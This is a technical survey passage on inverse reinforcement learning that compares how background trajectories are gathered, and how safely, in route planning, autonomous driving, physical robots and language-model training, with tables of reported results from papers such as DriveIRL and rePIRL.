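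In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) translate unfamiliar states into states the reward was fitted to. They worry that learned rewards depend on accidental features of the demonstrations. A robot that sees people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the people meant to keep liquids away from electronics.

1. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes and describes the intention in words, such as "pack art supplies".
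2. When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it matters to that intention. If it does, the method treats it as the matching object from training, so modelling clay becomes a paintbrush. Otherwise it counts as a distraction.
3. The original reward, unchanged, scores the translated scene.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by appearance tended to pair a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by name tended to pair the paintbrush with a toothbrush. A language model without the inferred intention also did worse, mostly because it missed relevant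 objects.

GIFT depends on how the language model words the intention. If the wording is too narrow or too broad, the matches will be wrong, and GIFT cannot yet abstain when a match is uncertain. The experiments also supplied symbolic descriptions of the objects, which a robot might get wrong if it had to produce them from camera images. The simulated tests used the reward to rank trajectories that the researchers had generated, and the physical robot trials used it to score small sets of prepared candidates. Neither trained a new policy to maximise the reward, so the effect of strong optimisation on GIFT's translated scenes is still unknown.

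## Can the needed trajectories be gathered cheaply and safely?

Refitting a reward as the policy changes helps only if someone can collect the new trajectories, which is easy in some applications and dangerous in others. Route planning, driving, physical robots and language models differ in what resources a rollout requires, whether the learner can start from a chosen state, and what happens when a rollout goes badly.

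### Route planning: alternatives that nobody has to drive

A navigation service tries to suggest the route a traveller would prefer, which depends on hills, safety and road surface as well as time. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward for these preferences from recorded trips. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn, so the dynamics are given by the road graph. The background trajectories are routes the traveller could have taken but didn't, and a computer can generate them without anyone driving. Resets are easy too, because a route search can begin on any segment.

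Scale is the difficulty because the graph has 200 million states and training used 110 million recorded routes. The usual maximum entropy calculation works backwards from the destination, one segment per round, so the start of a 500-segment trip has no usable value until round 500. Barnes and colleagues instead set each segment's initial value to the total reward of its best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search finds efficiently. If a segment has two routes to the destination, with total rewards of −10 and −11, its initial value is −10 and the correct soft value is about −9.7.

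Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, saves more time by considering varied routes only near the recorded trip:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward.
2. Model a driver who chooses somewhat randomly for the next H turns and then follows the best route.
3. Start this driver at every segment of the recorded trip and calculate which roads they would use.
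4. Repeat the calculation for a driver who first makes the recorded turn. Raise the reward of roads that this second driver uses more, and lower the reward of roads that they use less.

Step 3 is a reset to every state the expert visited. If H is unlimited, the rollouts from successive segments cancel, which leaves the ordinary maximum entropy comparison between the whole trip and rollouts from its origin. With H set to 10, the routes were the most accurate and training was 70% faster than with the ordinary method. Training the final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over a large cluster.

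The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched a held-out trip in nine test cities.

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, one number per link in the graph | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, network and link numbers together | 50.3% | 55.6% |

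Worldwide, the match rate for cars rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers, the relative gain in the test cities was about 24%. The next-best inverse method was within half a percent, so the choice of algorithm mattered little.

Most of the gain came from correcting individual links. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the penalty. Such corrections provide no information about roads without recorded trips. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied one region's model to another. Free background trajectories therefore did not remove the need for demonstrations with good coverage.

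The learned reward transfers to new destinations, which is why Barnes and colleagues learn a reward instead of a policy. A policy would need different turn probabilities for every destination. With a reward, the service can score each link once, store the results and run a fast search for each request.

About half the suggested routes still differ from the recorded ones. Some of these differences are unavoidable because two people may take different routes between the same places. The recordings come from people using the app's navigation, so they may partly reflect its earlier suggestions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't match users' true preferences. The graph also doesn't show how traffic would change if many drivers switched to a new route.

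### Driving: rollouts in recorded traffic

The road graph shows where a turn leads, but not how the driver behind will respond. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a learner in a simulator that replays recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Each simulation starts at a recorded moment and lets the learner control one car for up to ten seconds, while everyone else follows their recorded path.

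The car's next state is its current state plus an offset that the policy chooses. Because this rule is differentiable, training can directly calculate gradients that measure how an early decision affects the car's state seconds later. The method is a version of GAIL that uses these gradients, and its best variant adds a behaviour cloning loss. The table compares policies on 82,198 test segments, and all of the policies received the intended route. Success means following the route without colliding or leaving the road.

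| Training | Success | Segments with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 94.2% | 4.60% |
| Learner rollouts | 97.5% | 1.20% |
| Both | 98.2% | 0.77% |
| Replay of the expert | 98.6% | 0.05% |

This is good evidence that learner rollouts help on a large practical problem. The combined policy succeeds about as often as the expert but collides roughly 15 times as often, and the collision rate matters more for safety.

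Some of these collisions may be artefacts, because the recorded cars can't react to the learner. Suppose a recorded car follows 20 metres behind the learner, and both travel at 15 metres per second. If the learner slows to 10, the recorded car hits it four seconds later, although a real driver would have braked. When such rollouts serve as background trajectories, the learned reward may penalise slowing down.

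Bronstein and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing the eight nearest road users with simulated drivers that react. In busy scenes where the learner had to follow a new route, the combined policy's collision rate fell from 14.1% to 7.3%, and the cloned policy's from 32.3% to 17.2%. About half the collisions had depended on the other cars' inability to react. The lower rates could still be too high or too low, since simulated drivers may cause collisions themselves or give way more readily than real ones. Bronstein and colleagues note that it is hard to tell who is at fault.

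Another option is to give every simulated driver the reward being learned. Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a planner that works out all the vehicles' movements together. Each reward update then changes how everyone drives, which could destabilise training. They saw no such instability, but the same planner had generated their expert trajectories, so the test did not include human drivers.

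Researchers were still working on the simulators and the training methods in 2025. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) proposes a new simulator, a benchmark and a baseline that combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Driving: scoring candidate trajectories

A planner can also avoid learner rollouts by generating the background trajectories from a formula. DriveIRL, from Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works in three stages:

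1. Generate 50 to 150 possible trajectories along the route, with accelerations that range from hard braking to a moderate speed-up.
2. Discard any that fail a safety check. The check asks whether the car could follow the trajectory for one second, then brake, and still stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard.
3. Score the rest with a neural network and follow the best one.

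The network is trained with the maximum entropy model, but the partition function Z is now a sum over the candidates, so it can be calculated exactly. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) had already used knowledge of how vehicles move to estimate Z efficiently.

The human driver's recorded path is never exactly one of the candidates. When Phan-Minh and colleagues used the recorded path as the positive example, the comfort score was 0.55, compared with 0.84 when they used the closest candidate. They explain that the human path comes from a different distribution and isn't available when the car drives itself. The network may have learned to recognise human paths instead of good driving.

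Randomly shifting the car's starting state during training, including its sideways position by about 0.8 metres, also helped. Without these shifts, the tailgating measure rose from 0.015 to 0.055. Shifts about twice as large led to slightly less safe driving than the moderate ones.

They then tested the planner on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. Even if undesired behaviour occurred once every 2.3 miles on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 6.9 miles.

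The task was also narrow, because the researchers removed lane changes from the training data and every candidate trajectory returns to the planned route. A reward function can only select a manoeuvre that is among the candidates.

### Physical robots: the cost of trying again

A robot that handles objects often has to learn by touching them. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts use time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or reset the scene. A failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

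HyPER, one of the more sample-efficient methods in simulation, ran for 150,000 steps. A physical robot making 20 decisions a second would need about two hours of movement to match this. If each attempt lasted 10 seconds, there would be 750 attempts, and 30 seconds of tidying after each would add more than six hours. If one attempt in a hundred broke something, there would be seven or eight breakages. Guided cost learning needed only about 90 background trajectories for its dish-rack task, which would take about an hour, including tidying, under the same assumptions, but it began with a controller fitted to demonstrations.

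Resetting to an expert state is also harder on a real robot than in a simulator. A robot arm can return to a recorded pose by itself, but it can't put half the almonds back into a cup it has already emptied. Someone has to recreate the scene, and may not do so exactly.

A simulator avoids these problems but introduces errors of its own. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with other surfaces uncertain. Suppose a robot pushes a mug and lets it slide. The sliding distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient. If the simulator uses 0.25 and the real value is 0.20, a push that moves the mug 20 centimetres in simulation moves it 25 on the real table, so the mug falls if the edge is 22 centimetres away.

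This error affects the reward as well as the policy. The simulated mug never falls, so the background trajectories contain no falls and the fitted reward may not penalise them. More simulated rollouts would repeat the error, but a few real pushes with an unbreakable mug would reveal it. A learned model can have the same problem, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a model's errors can accumulate over imagined trajectories.

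Timing is another source of error. Gao and colleagues observe that objects keep moving while a robot senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the arm reaches it. A simulator that pauses while the policy computes leaves out this delay.

### Language models: every prefix is a reset

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *InverseRLignment* that the dynamics are therefore known, so a learner can generate its own trajectories even when nobody is available to judge them. Any unfinished text can serve as a starting state.

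They also show that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is behaviour cloning. To go further, they fitted a reward from answers written by GPT-4 and used it to improve two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. They fitted the reward by comparing the learner's answers before and after fine-tuning. A classifier trained to tell GPT-4's answers from the learner's, as in GAIL, can succeed by recognising GPT-4's wording or format, which has little to do with quality. As in D-REX, the reward comes from comparing a worse policy with a better one, without a person judging either. Using the fine-tuned learner's answers in place of GPT-4's also resembles DriveIRL's replacement of the human path with the nearest candidate.

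The fine-tuned model then generated several answers to each question, and the reward was used to pick one. GPT-4 judged the chosen answer better than an ordinary answer from the fine-tuned model in 93% of comparisons on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. Against answers chosen using a reward trained on preference labels, the method won 42% and lost 23% of comparisons on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. GPT-4 also provided the demonstrations, so it may have favoured its own style. The work is mainly of historical interest because the models are small and older.

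Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming. Their expert is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 problems in each subject. The learners have about 3 and 4 billion parameters. In each round, the method does the following:

1. The learner writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks whether they are correct.
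2. Correct solutions join the expert's, and failed ones become the background trajectories.
3. A reward model, which scores every token, learns to give the expert set higher scores than the failed solutions. Importance weights correct for how likely the learner was to write each failed one.
4. The learner trains on a weighted sum of the correctness check and the learned reward, in a ratio of 1 to 0.05 or 0.1.

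As in other long tasks, the importance weights can be very uneven. If two failed solutions of 1,000 tokens have the same learned reward, but one has token probabilities that are 1% lower on average, its weight is about 23,000 times as large. Wu and colleagues calculate the weights in logarithms, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't make the weights more even.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. PRIME and RL Tango, both from 2025, also reward intermediate steps. PRIME derives these rewards from the correctness of final answers, while RL Tango trains a second language model to score the steps. The row for repeated completions uses a reward model from Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that resets to a partial solution, completes it several times and counts how often the answer is right.

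| Method | Maths, 3B model | Programming, 3B | Maths, 4B model | Programming, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Correctness reward only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then correctness reward | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RL Tango | 30.2 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
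| Repeated completions | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Cloning the expert's solutions made both models worse in both subjects. One possible explanation is misspecification, since a small model may copy the form of a stronger model's reasoning without being able to carry it out. Training on the learner's own solutions usually did better, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because cloning doesn't use the correctness check.

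rePIRL scored 1.8 to 4.3 points higher than the correctness reward alone. (The paper's text gives 2.8 for the smallest gain, but its table implies 1.8.) AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems, accounts for 1.3 of those 1.8 points, and rePIRL only matched the model's score before training on it. The gains on the 4B model are more convincing. Training took moderately longer, at 13.3 hours instead of 9 for the 3B model on mathematics.

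In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model on the learned reward without the correctness reward. They report a 13.6% improvement on the MATH-500 benchmark over the original score of 46. The new score is 59.6 if they mean percentage points, well above the 52.0 from cloning, but about 52.3 if they mean a relative gain, which is about the same as cloning. The reward model may also have used the correctness check to sort the learner's solutions, so this is not a clean test of demonstrations alone.

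The reward did better in a test of reuse. Wu and colleagues froze the learned reward and used it, without the correctness reward, to train a fresh copy of the 4B model on another set of mathematics problems. The result was comparable to training with the correctness reward. On problems the original model could not solve, the learned reward led to early progress, while the correctness reward alone led to almost none. Checking final answers gives no information to a learner that always fails, as in the tree with one rewarding leaf.

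A bad rollout in these experiments produces only bad text, but a model acting through live tools can send a message or delete a file, and returning to an earlier prefix does not undo either action.

### Which sources suit each setting

| Setting | Cost of a rollout | Resets | Effect of a bad rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | Computing time | To any road segment | None outside the computer |
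| Driving | Computing time, or supervised miles | Easy in a simulator, impractical on the road | Misleading data in a simulator, a possible crash on the road |
| Physical robots | Machine time and often a person's time | Often by hand | Damage, or a scene that someone must restore |
| Language models without live tools | Computing time | To any prefix | None outside the computer |

Starting from the expert's states suits route planning, because resetting to those states takes no extra work and the recorded trips show which parts of a very large graph matter. Learner rollouts are just as safe in route planning, but computing them for whole trips takes longer and did not improve accuracy.

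Combining learner rollouts in a simulator with perturbed starting states is well suited to driving. The simulator is most useful when other road users react realistically. On real roads, there is a stronger case for using recorded data and having a person who can take over.

The consequences of failure on physical robots strengthen the case for using recorded data and for disturbing the expert during demonstrations. Learner rollouts are still needed to find errors that don't appear in simulation, but a team can run relatively few of them and has to choose them carefully.

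For language models without live tools, sampling from the learner is the better choice, with expert data mixed in where the learner would otherwise always fail. Rollouts are easy to generate in this setting, so most of the effort goes into judging them. A program can check a mathematical answer, but someone still has to supply good examples or judge the answers when the question is about what is helpful or harmless.
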